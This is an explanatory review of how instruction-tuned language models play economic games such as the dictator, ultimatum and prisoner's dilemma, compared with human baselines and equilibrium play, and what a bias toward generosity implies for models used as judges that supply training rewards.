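# Cooperative and prosocial bias of instruction-tuned language models in economic games, and what it predicts about them as judges

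## The games, the benchmarks and the judge's role

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules and payoffs. Economists and psychologists have used them for decades to measure how much people share, trust, cooperate and retaliate when money is at stake. Researchers have since had chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, play the same games. Many models from 2022 to 2024 gave more and cooperated more often than people do. Newer models are less generous, at least in some settings. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that six recent models always defected in one-shot social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate.

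A model has a prosocial bias if it tends to choose or favour outcomes that benefit others or equalise payoffs, beyond a stated benchmark. The bias matters in practice because developers also use chat models as judges. A judge model reads a record of what another AI agent did and returns a score, a label or a preference, which can influence the agent's further training.

Suppose a chat model has to rate how well an agent played a ten-round game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. The agent defected every time against a partner that always cooperated, and won 50 points to 0. Had both cooperated throughout, each would have finished with 30. No strategy could have earned more than 50 against this partner, so on points alone the agent deserves top marks. A model that favours even outcomes, or counts the partner's losses, may still mark it down. If the user wanted an agent that wins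 points, the low mark is a mistake, and an agent trained on such marks will learn to give points away.

### The five games

Most of the evidence comes from five games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) says the games suit language models because they have analytical solutions, come with ample data on how people play them, and have instructions that are easy to put into plain text.

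In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum, say 10 euros, and decides how much to give to a second player, who makes no decision. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible.

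The **public goods game** usually has three or more players. Each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In the three-player version of Tewolde and colleagues, each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units, compared with 1 unit each if nobody does. If two contribute and the third does not, the third ends with 2 units and the contributors with 1 each.

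In the **trust game**, an investor decides how much of an endowment to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. In one simple version, the investor has 5 dollars, which become 20 if sent, and the trustee either returns 10 or keeps all 20. A trustee who cares only about money keeps all 20. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both miss out on the gain they could have shared.

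In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his computer tournaments around 1980, and the worked examples below use them as the standard matrix. Each cell lists the row player's points first.

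| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Yet both players would be better off if they both cooperated, earning 3 each instead of 1.

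*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) states the two conditions that researchers usually impose on the payoffs. The order T > R > P > S makes defection dominant, and the inequality 2R > T + S makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest joint earnings. The standard matrix meets both conditions. Its 2R is 6 and its T + S is 5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 if they both always cooperated.

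Repetition changes the result if the players do not know which round is the last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5 points and then 1 point a round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. A model that cooperates in a long game of uncertain length may therefore be playing an equilibrium, which is impossible for a model that cooperates in a single round. If both players know which round is the last, equilibrium play is to defect in every round. Cooperating in the last round cannot earn a later reward, so both players defect there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

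### Three benchmarks for "too cooperative"

Researchers measure excess cooperation against human play, equilibrium play, or the goal the user set. The same result can look quite different depending on the baseline.

A hypothetical model that cooperates in 60% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with the standard matrix is about 23 percentage points more cooperative than people, who cooperate in roughly 37% of one-shot games. It is 60 points more cooperative than equilibrium play, which is never to cooperate. If the user had asked for the largest possible total for both players, the model should always have cooperated, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. By that standard, it cooperated 40 points too little. If the user had asked it to maximise its own score, it should never have cooperated.

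Each benchmark also has a weakness. Equilibrium play, as computed above, depends on the assumption that a player wants only points. A player who also cares about the other's earnings can cooperate without making a mistake. Gächter and colleagues are careful to present their payoffs as sums of money and make no claim about how those sums relate to what a person values. Human play varies with the payoffs, the procedure and the people. The user's goal is the most relevant benchmark for a system that works on someone's behalf, but it exists only where someone has stated a goal, and it differs between users. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the example of a student who might refuse only ultimatum offers below 30% of the sum and a wealthier person who might refuse any below 60%. Many experiments on chat models describe the rules but set no goal, so generous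 play in them is evidence of the model's default behavior and not of disobedience.

### How people play

Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64% of human dictators give something and that the average gift is 28.3% of the endowment. Offers are higher in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject them. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with responders rejecting 16% of offers. Proposers may offer more partly because they fear rejection, so dictator giving is the cleaner measure of generosity. It also depends on the setting, however, and falls by about half under double-blind procedures, which hide from the experimenter who gave what.

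The usual figure for human cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is 37%. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) takes it from a meta-analysis and compares it with the choices of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, in an experiment from *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024). An older meta-analysis by Sally (1995) found average cooperation of 47.4% across 37 studies, with a range from 5% to 96.9%.

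Part of that spread comes from the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, used 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants to relate cooperation to three indices of the payoff matrix. Risk, (P − S)/P, is the share of the punishment payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Temptation, (T − R)/T, measures the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Efficiency, (R − P)/R, measures the gain from mutual cooperation. In Mengel's data, risk best explained the differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed those data using only the 36 games that meet both conditions on the payoffs, and the effect of risk became small and statistically insignificant. In their own experiments, temptation lowered cooperation and risk had no significant effect.

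These effects are large enough to change how chat models compare with humans. In one of the games that Gächter and colleagues gave to 62 students, defecting against a cooperator paid 12 and mutual cooperation paid 10.8, and 65% of the students cooperated. A model that cooperates 65% of the time in that game matches the human level, even though its rate is far above the usual human average. The standard matrix is less favorable to cooperation, with a risk index of 1, a temptation index of 0.4 and an efficiency index of 0.67. For these values, the regression equations that Gächter and colleagues report predict human cooperation of about 31% when estimated on all 73 games in the sample, and about 26% when estimated on the 36 games. Both equations fit loosely, so the predictions are rough, but they suggest that 37% is, if anything, a little high as a human benchmark for the standard matrix.

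In public goods games, people typically start by contributing between 40% and 60% of their endowment. Contributions then fall, and about 70% of players contribute nothing in the last round. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) analysed 27 studies with 711 groups and found higher contributions where a contributed unit returns more to each player, where players can communicate and where groups stay together. Experienced participants contribute less. A chat model's answer to a single question about a public goods game is comparable only with people's opening contributions, not with their contributions after several rounds of watching others free-ride.

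The trust game has the largest pool of data and perhaps the least stable baseline. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. How much investors send depends on whether the experimenter pays everyone or draws the payments at random, and on whether the counterpart is real or simulated. Both findings matter for chat models, which receive no money and often face an imaginary partner. Johnson and Mislin's earlier working paper, *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust to differences in experimental procedure.

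### Two ways to write down a preference for others

Economists describe such behaviour by adding terms to a player's utility, the quantity the player is assumed to maximise. The best-known version comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. For two players it reads:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here U is the player's utility, x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's payoff. The gap when the player is behind is max(y − x, 0), and the gap when the player is ahead is max(x − y, 0); each is zero otherwise. The weights α and β measure how much the player dislikes being behind and being ahead, respectively. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below one and no larger than α. When both weights are zero, only the player's own payoff counts.

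In the ultimatum game, α determines which offers a responder rejects. A responder who accepts a share s, smaller than half of a sum of 1, gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α), which is one third of the sum if α is 1. In the dictator game, β determines how much the dictator gives. Each cent given away costs the dictator one cent and narrows the gap by two, so giving raises utility if β is above 1/2 and lowers it if β is below 1/2. Such a dictator gives exactly half or nothing. Many people give something in between, so the formula is a simplification.

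A simpler form drops the gaps and counts the other player's payoff directly:

V = x + w · y

V is again the player's utility, and the altruism weight w is how much the player values one point for the other player relative to one point for themselves. A player with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 values both players' points equally, and one with a negative w is spiteful.

Both formulas can be applied to a judge, which has no payoff of its own, by letting x be the payoff of the agent under review and y that of its partner. The judge then objects to the 50 to 0 record for a different reason under each formula. With inequality aversion, it subtracts something for the 50-point gap. With a positive altruism weight, it subtracts nothing from the winner's 50 points but rates mutual cooperation higher than it would without the weight, because the partner would have earned 30. The difference shows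 when an agent defects only to protect itself and both players end up poor but equal. Inequality aversion adds no penalty because there is no gap, but a judge with a positive altruism weight still counts the points that the partner didn't earn.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Given the rules of the dictator game, a base model continues the document in a way that resembles its training text, so it may produce an answer or another paragraph of instructions. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and match preferred answers. They show it examples of good replies, and they commonly have people or other models compare pairs of replies, then adjust the network to make the preferred kind more likely. The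 result is an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model or, in some papers, an aligned model. A reasoning model is an instruction-tuned model further trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

Pretraining and instruction tuning could each produce generous play. The pretraining text contains many stories, textbooks and discussions in which sharing is the decent thing to do. During instruction tuning, the people who compare replies may prefer considerate ones, and the model's habit of being considerate in conversation may carry over to its choices about points in a game. Only comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning can separate the two explanations.

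### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher numbers. The rule that produces the number is difficult to write for aims such as "negotiate firmly but fairly". A judge model can replace the rule, an approach that Kwon and colleagues turned into a general training framework. The judge's output serves as a proxy reward, which reaches the agent in four steps.

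1. A program turns the trajectory, the record of the agent's states and actions over an episode, into text. For the ten-round game this would be a list of moves and points.
2. The judge model reads that text together with a description of the task and of the user's goal, and gives a verdict, for instance "yes" or "no" to the question whether the agent's behaviour met the goal.
3. A second program converts the verdict into a number, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
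4. The learning algorithm uses the number to update the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and the agent plays the next episode.

The agent in this loop receives only the judge's scores, not the user's goal. A judge that is equally harsh towards every trajectory does no harm, because taking one point off every score doesn't change the ranking. But if the user asked for as many points as possible and the judge answers "no" to the 50 to 0 record and "yes" to a 30 to 30 record, the ranking is wrong and the policy moves away from what the user wanted. Such a "no" can have causes other than prosocial bias. The judge may have misread who won, or it may have taken "played well" to include playing fairly because the prompt left room for that. The answer should be called prosocial bias only if the record and the goal were clear and the judge favoured the partner's interests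 anyway.

### Player, predictor, adviser, judge

Experiments on chat models and economic games differ in the role they give the model. A *player* chooses its own move. A *predictor* forecasts what people will choose. An *adviser* recommends a move to someone else, who bears the consequences. A *judge* evaluates past behaviour. It may give a score or, in research on reputation, label a player good or bad for helping or refusing to help.

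A model can play a prisoner's dilemma, predict how people will play it, advise a player or judge a player's choice, and the right answer can differ between these roles. For a player, "Which option do you choose?" has no correct answer until someone sets a goal. The correct answer to "How many people out of a hundred will cooperate?" is about 37, and a model that gives it may be well informed about people without being cooperative itself. An adviser whose client wants the most money from a single round should recommend defection, and a judge with the same goal in its prompt should give a defector a higher mark than a cooperator.

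Human play is the natural benchmark for a model that predicts what people will do, and a reasonable one for a model that plays the game itself. It can mislead when the model is a judge, because how people play is poor evidence of how they grade. Someone who defects in an anonymous game may still disapprove of a stranger who defects, so a 37% cooperation rate is compatible with a large majority thinking well of cooperators. A judge model should be compared with human verdicts on the same trajectories. If the user has stated a goal, that goal takes precedence over both human play and human verdicts.

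## One-shot experiments on giving, splitting and cooperating

In a one-shot game the model makes a single decision and never meets the other player again, so generous play is easier to interpret than in a repeated game. In most of these experiments the model is the player, but some prompts ask it for advice or tell it to answer as a human would, which can change its choices a great deal.

### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

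Brookins and DeBacker ran their two games on gpt-3.5-turbo in June 2023. In their dictator prompt, which Lu and colleagues reproduce, the model has 10 euros, does not know the recipient, and must state only the amount to transfer, without reasons. GPT-3.5 gave more on average than people do. It never kept the whole sum, whereas more than a third of human dictators do.

The prisoner's dilemma prompt labels the two options A and B, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" cannot affect the answer. GPT-3.5 chose the cooperative option 65.4% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people. About 28% of its responses contained no clear choice. If the 65.4% refers only to the clear answers, counting every unclear response as a defection would lower the rate to about 47%, which is still above the human rate. The prompt also includes an instruction to pretend to be a human, so the model's answer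 is partly a prediction of what a person would do. Even as a prediction, the rate is too high, because people cooperated much less often.

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, used a much larger human sample, tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. They gave versions of ChatGPT the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a prisoner's dilemma, and a risk game in which a player opens boxes for money and loses everything if an opened box holds a bomb. In their test, they drew one answer from the chatbot and one from a random person, and compared which was more typical of people. By this standard, ChatGPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a random person. Where the chatbots' choices differed from the human average, though, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative.

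A model that always gives half looks human in any single draw, because half is one of the most common gifts among human dictators, but it gives far more than the human average of 28%. Mei and colleagues estimate that the chatbots act as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. That corresponds to an altruism weight of 1, and a player with that weight always cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard matrix. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did not cooperate in such games, but the 2026 evidence on giving and splitting is more mixed.

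### Offers above one half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, tested six models in the ultimatum game. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and told the model that the other player was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, in a fresh conversation each time. In half of the proposer prompts, the model divided money between itself and the other player, and in the rest it advised a user on how much to propose. In a separate set of prompts, the model had to give the lowest share that a responder should accept.

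| Model | Average offer as proposer | Lowest acceptable share as responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

*Averages over all stakes and both kinds of prompt. The figures with a B give the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.*

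Human proposers offer about 40%, so GPT-5 mini's offers are much closer to equilibrium play than to human behavior, while Mistral and the small Llama model offer more than half. Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half the "altruistic" mode. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequality aversion cannot explain these offers, because each dollar beyond half leaves the proposer a dollar poorer and further behind the responder.

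Fear of rejection does not explain these offers well either, although it is the most common theme in the reasons the models gave. Mistral, advising a person on splitting $10 with an AI, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 so that the AI would accept. Even if one responder in five rejected an equal split, offering $5 would earn $4 on average, compared with $1 for offering $9. Some of the reasons contain plain errors about game theory. A few recommend tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that stated reasons do not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

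The difference between playing and advising is largest in Llama 3.3 70B. When $10 is to be divided with an AI, its estimated offer in the study's most detailed regression is about 92% if it plays for itself and about 7% if it advises a person. Its overall average is 44%, which is far from both estimates.

Who the other player is also matters. According to the same regression, the DeepSeek model, playing for itself, offered people about half at every stake, but its offers to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. The size of the stake should make no difference to a player who cares only about money, and it made almost none to GPT-5 mini. In four of the other models, the share offered fell by 5 to 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the stake. By contrast, when Gemma advised people who faced an AI, it recommended giving away a larger share of larger sums.

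Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the attainable payoff each proposer forgoes. They assume that human responders reject offers below 25%, so a proposer can keep at most $7.50 of $10. A proposer who offers $5 forgoes a third of that, and one who offers $2 forgoes all of it because the responder rejects the offer. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, forgoes about 8% against another AI and about 60% against a person. It loses more against people because it offers them about 18% on average, which is more than it offers an AI but still below the assumed threshold.

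Araujo and Uhlig see the larger losses against people as possible evidence that instruction tuning has made models too polite to maximise profit. That explanation fits Mistral, but GPT-5 mini's and Gemma's losses against people come mostly from offering too little. The study also includes no base models, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning caused the generous offers.

### Separating generosity from strategy

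The recipient can refuse an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so comparing a player's choices in the two games shows how much of an offer is strategic. If a player offers 4 out of 10 euros as a proposer and gives 3 as a dictator, then 3 of the 4 euros are generosity and the remaining one is meant to avoid rejection.

The comparison can also reveal that a player has misunderstood the games. A player who understands both should never offer less as a proposer than it gives as a dictator. Suppose its preferred gift as a dictator is 4 euros. If it offered 3 euros as a proposer, it would be proposing a split it likes less, with at least as high a risk of being rejected and getting nothing.

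Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They took their instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India and published in 2011. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, which was equivalent to between less than two hours and about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and wrote a matching dictator version. They told the model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees, and tested each model 150 times on each combination of game, stake and wealth.

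| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

*Simple averages over the five stakes, calculated from the results that Polachek and colleagues report. Model names follow their text. Their list of versions instead gives GPT-5 for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.1.*

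Only the first five models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not do so at the highest stake. DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1 gave little or nothing when the recipient could not refuse, so nearly everything they offered as proposers was strategic. GPT-5.1 gave a third of the sum when the recipient could not refuse, and offered 11 points more when the responder could.

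GPT-4 gave almost half as a dictator but less than a quarter when the other player could reject the offer. No consistent mix of generosity and caution explains this. Polachek and colleagues conclude that five of the ten models do not grasp the strategic difference between the games. However, the difference in prompts may also explain the result. Both prompts state that the lowest offer earns the proposer the most, but the ultimatum prompt includes a longer argument for it, which may have influenced a model that tends to follow suggestions. Sonnet 4.5 is also a borderline case. At 2,000 rupees it gave 20% as a dictator and offered 40% as a proposer, but the pattern was reversed at the other four stakes.

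Polachek and colleagues then compared the models' ultimatum offers with those of the Indian participants. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than people at every stake that both faced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less, and the other four models offered more than people at some stakes and less at others.

GPT-4o looks more generous than people here because the human benchmark is unusually low. Andersen's proposers offered 19% on average, about half the usual figure, after reading instructions that the experimenters had designed to draw out low offers. GPT-4o read nearly the same instructions and offered about a third, more than Andersen's proposers but less than the usual 40%. The dictator gifts have no matching human benchmark, because Andersen and colleagues ran only the ultimatum game.

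The models also responded to the stakes differently from people. The Indian proposers offered a steadily smaller share as the sum rose, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the share it offered at every step. Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8%, 14% and 13% as the sum rose, which is hard to connect with any motive. Nine models offered less when they had 493 rupees beforehand, with drops of about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. Prior wealth made no significant difference to people's offers.

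### What an equal split shows

Chat models often give exactly half. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 did so in every response at three of the five stakes. Brookins and DeBacker interpreted GPT-3.5's equal splits as fairness, but half is also what economists call a focal point, an obvious number to name when asked how to divide a sum. A dictator who cares about the recipient's earnings but doesn't mind inequality may also choose half.

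An experimenter can separate these motives by multiplying whatever the dictator gives by a number m. A dictator who has 10 euros and gives g euros keeps 10 − g, and the recipient gets m · g.

A dictator who splits evenly out of habit gives 5 euros whatever m is. One who strongly dislikes inequality equalises the final amounts, 10 − g and m · g, by giving 10/(1 + m). One with an altruism weight of 1 maximises the total, 10 − g + m · g, and so gives all 10 euros if m is above 1 and nothing if m is below 1.

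| Multiplier m | Focal point | Strong inequality aversion | Altruism weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 euros | 6.67 euros | 0 euros |
| 1 | 5 euros | 5 euros | any amount |
| 3 | 5 euros | 2.50 euros | 10 euros |

In the standard game the multiplier m is 1, and a gift of 5 euros is consistent with every column. As m rises, an inequality-averse dictator gives less and an altruistic one gives more. The middle column assumes a weight β above 2/3. Each euro given away costs the dictator one euro and narrows the gap between the players by 1 + m euros, so a dictator with a smaller β would keep everything when m is 0.5.

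In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated Brookins and DeBacker's dictator experiment with a multiplier of this kind. They concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's donations reflect a focal point rather than fairness. For ChatGPT-4o, altruism explained the decisions better than inequality aversion. So an equal split in the standard game can have different causes in two models from the same company.

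Giving half at every multiplier is also consistent with one particular form of altruism, although habit is the simpler explanation. A dictator who values both payoffs, but values each additional euro less, and so maximises ln(10 − g) + ln(m · g), also gives 5 euros at every multiplier. The cause matters for predicting behaviour in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player with a high altruism weight should cooperate. A habit of halving gives little reason to expect generosity there, because the game has no midpoint to choose.

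Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, looked at the whole distribution of gifts instead of the average. The study ran 10,000 trials per model on GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Each trial assigned the model a random persona, including age, income, occupation and personality type. Trials also varied in whether the recipient was a stranger or a friend, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

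Most of the models' gifts were either nothing or half of the money, while human gifts are more spread out. In the meta-analysis that Ma uses for comparison, 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything, and about four in ten give some other amount. Averages can hide this difference. A model that gave nothing in half of its trials and half of the money in the rest would average 25%, close to the human average of 28%.

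The personas did little to make the models behave more like people. Ma compared the effects of age, education, income and other persona traits with findings from experiments on people. GPT-4o did not match the human pattern on any demographic variable, and its assigned personality type had no significant effect on its giving. Assigning a higher household income made Gemma and Llama models more generous and Phi and Qwen models less generous.

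In Ma's trials, the model also had to report how much each player would end up with, which served as an arithmetic check. Llama 3.1 70B got this right in 96% of trials and the smallest Qwen model in 5%. If a model cannot work out these amounts, its giving is weak evidence of any preference.

### Imaginary money, famous games and small changes of wording

Nobody paid the models in these experiments. Polachek and colleagues retained the original promise of a private cash payment after a session of about 15 minutes, but a chat model cannot collect it. When a person gives away 5 euros, the gift is evidence of a preference because it leaves them 5 euros poorer, whereas a model gives up no money by answering generously.

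This objection is serious when chat models stand in for human participants, but weaker when the question is how a model will handle someone else's money. Software that negotiates for a company isn't paid either, and Araujo and Uhlig present their experiment as a test of such delegated decisions. It is still unclear whether choices about imaginary sums carry over to a real account. Most of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested did react to the size of the sum in the prompt, but the sum was only described to them and they did not stand to gain it.

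The models may also be repeating what they have read about these games. Textbooks and papers have described the ultimatum game for more than 40 years, so a model could give a typical human offer without working through the choice. Polachek and colleagues print two of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering, and both draw on the literature. In them, the model names the ultimatum game and writes that proposers tend to offer 30% to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%. One text also suggests that the experiment might be testing whether participants follow the advice in the instructions. It switches between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees out of 20 and ends with 5.

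Araujo and Uhlig call this possibility "Parrot Mode" and conclude from the models' written reasons that copying plays little or no role. Those reasons are poor evidence, since Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn about how far to trust them. The offers are better evidence, because a model that copied published results would offer between 40% and 50%, while the averages in their experiment range from 7.5% to 67.9%. Familiarity with the literature may still shape the answers less directly. The multiplier that Dodivers and Rafai added is a useful safeguard, because an equal split remembered from the standard game no longer equalises the payoffs.

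The most damaging objection is probably that the results are sensitive to wording. Polachek and colleagues ran a second version of their ultimatum prompt that added one sentence telling the model to respond as if it were human, although the first version already opened with almost the same instruction. In their regressions, the repetition raised offers by about 30 percentage points in Kimi K1.5, 21 in Opus 4.1 and 15 in GPT-4, but lowered them by about 7 in Sonnet 4.5. Both versions also call for a human-like answer, so the offers reflect a mixture of how the model plays and its predictions of how people play.

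GPT models were less generous than DeepSeek models in one of the two 2026 studies and more generous in the other. With Araujo and Uhlig's short prompts, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% and the DeepSeek model 33%. When Polachek and colleagues used the long instructions from the Indian experiment, GPT-5.1 offered 45% and DeepSeek-R1 4%. The wording may not be the only cause, because Araujo and Uhlig tested smaller, related models.

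## Repeated-game experiments on retaliation and forgiveness

When the same two players play repeatedly and can both see what happened in earlier rounds, they can practice reciprocity, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A player can also build a reputation with that partner. A partner who has learned that defection brings retaliation has a reason to cooperate, so the reputation can earn the player points in later rounds.

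A model may cooperate in round 6 of a ten-round game because it gives weight to its partner's points, or only because defecting could reduce its own points in rounds 7 to 10. Repetition is one of the mechanisms Tewolde and colleagues tested for making cooperation advantageous. To find out why a model cooperates, experimenters can script the partner, for instance to defect once, and record what the model does next.

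### One defection in ten rounds

Three simple strategies describe most of the behavior such a test can reveal. **Always-cooperate** cooperates whatever the partner does. **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. **Permanent retaliation**, or grim trigger, cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after the partner has defected. Always-cooperate forgives at once, tit-for-tat forgives when the partner cooperates again, and permanent retaliation never forgives.

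Suppose each strategy plays ten rounds with the standard matrix against a scripted partner that defects in round 3 and cooperates in the other nine, regardless of the strategy's moves. All three strategies earn 6 points in the first two rounds and nothing in round 3. Always-cooperate then earns 3 points in each of the last seven rounds and finishes with 27. Tit-for-tat defects once, in round 4, for 5 points, then cooperates again for another 18 and finishes with 29. Permanent retaliation earns 5 points in each of the last seven rounds and finishes with 41.

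If the partner also plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in round 3, always-cooperate still gets 27 points. A tit-for-tat player and this partner then take turns punishing each other, so each alternates between 0 and 5 points and finishes with 26. Permanent retaliation earns 5 points in round 4, then 1 point in each of the last six rounds as both players defect, for a total of 17.

| Player's strategy | Scripted partner | Tit-for-tat partner who slips once |
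|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 27, 32 | 27, 32 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 29, 29 | 26, 26 |
| **Permanent retaliation** | 41, 11 | 17, 17 |

*Total points over ten rounds, the player's first and the partner's second.*

Unconditional forgiveness scores 14 points less than permanent retaliation against the scripted partner, but 10 points more against the partner that reacts. Whether the same forgiving moves are generous or good play can therefore depend on the experiment.

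### Partners who defect at random

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two Meta chat models, Llama 2 and Llama 3 (both in their 70-billion-parameter versions). Each model played 100-round games against partners that ignored its moves and cooperated with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across games. The prompt told the model to collect as many points as possible in the long run and listed the last ten rounds. They ran each game 100 times.

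Fontana and colleagues first checked that the models understood the game by asking about the rules, past moves and current totals. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. Llama 2's behavior depended heavily on how much of the game's history the prompt contained. Against a partner that always defected, it switched to defection within about ten rounds. When the prompt contained the whole history, it drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50, but with only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect that the drift came from a preference for positive words combined with trouble handling long prompts. Without this comparison, the drift could have been mistaken for unusual forgiveness.

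With the shorter history, Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated 40% of the time or less. Its cooperation rose steeply once the partner's rate passed 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5 responded less to its partner's behavior. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with partners that defected more than half the time, but never reached full cooperation, even with a partner that never defected.

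Fontana and colleagues also estimated which known strategy best explained each model's moves. The best match for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 was permanent retaliation against hostile partners and unconditional cooperation with friendly ones. Llama 2 switched abruptly when its partner defected less than about 30% of the time. Below that rate, both models forgave readily and seldom retaliated. Tit-for-tat succeeds because it avoids defecting first, retaliates promptly and forgives afterwards, and no model showed all three traits against any partner.

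Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every partner that defected at all, and in nearly all rounds with the partner that never defected. Fontana and colleagues call this exploitative, but it also fits permanent retaliation, the strategy that best matched Llama 3 throughout. If a partner defects in 10% of rounds, its first defection comes after about ten rounds on average, so a player that retaliates permanently will cooperate in only about 10 rounds out of 100. An exploitative player would also have defected against the partner that always cooperated, but Llama 3 rarely did.

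Because these partners do not react, defecting earns more in every round and does not reduce later payoffs. With the standard matrix, a player whose partner cooperates 70% of the time averages 3.8 points a round by always defecting and 2.1 by always cooperating. Some early cooperation is reasonable while a player is learning how the partner behaves, but 100 rounds is long enough to find out. Given the goal in the prompt, the cooperation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 with friendly partners is a prosocial bias, or at least a mistake that loses them points and benefits the partner.

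Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than humans, but this comparison is less secure. Their human benchmark comes from earlier experiments in which people played other people, who could retaliate and reciprocate, so the participants faced a different problem from the models.

### A partner who defects once

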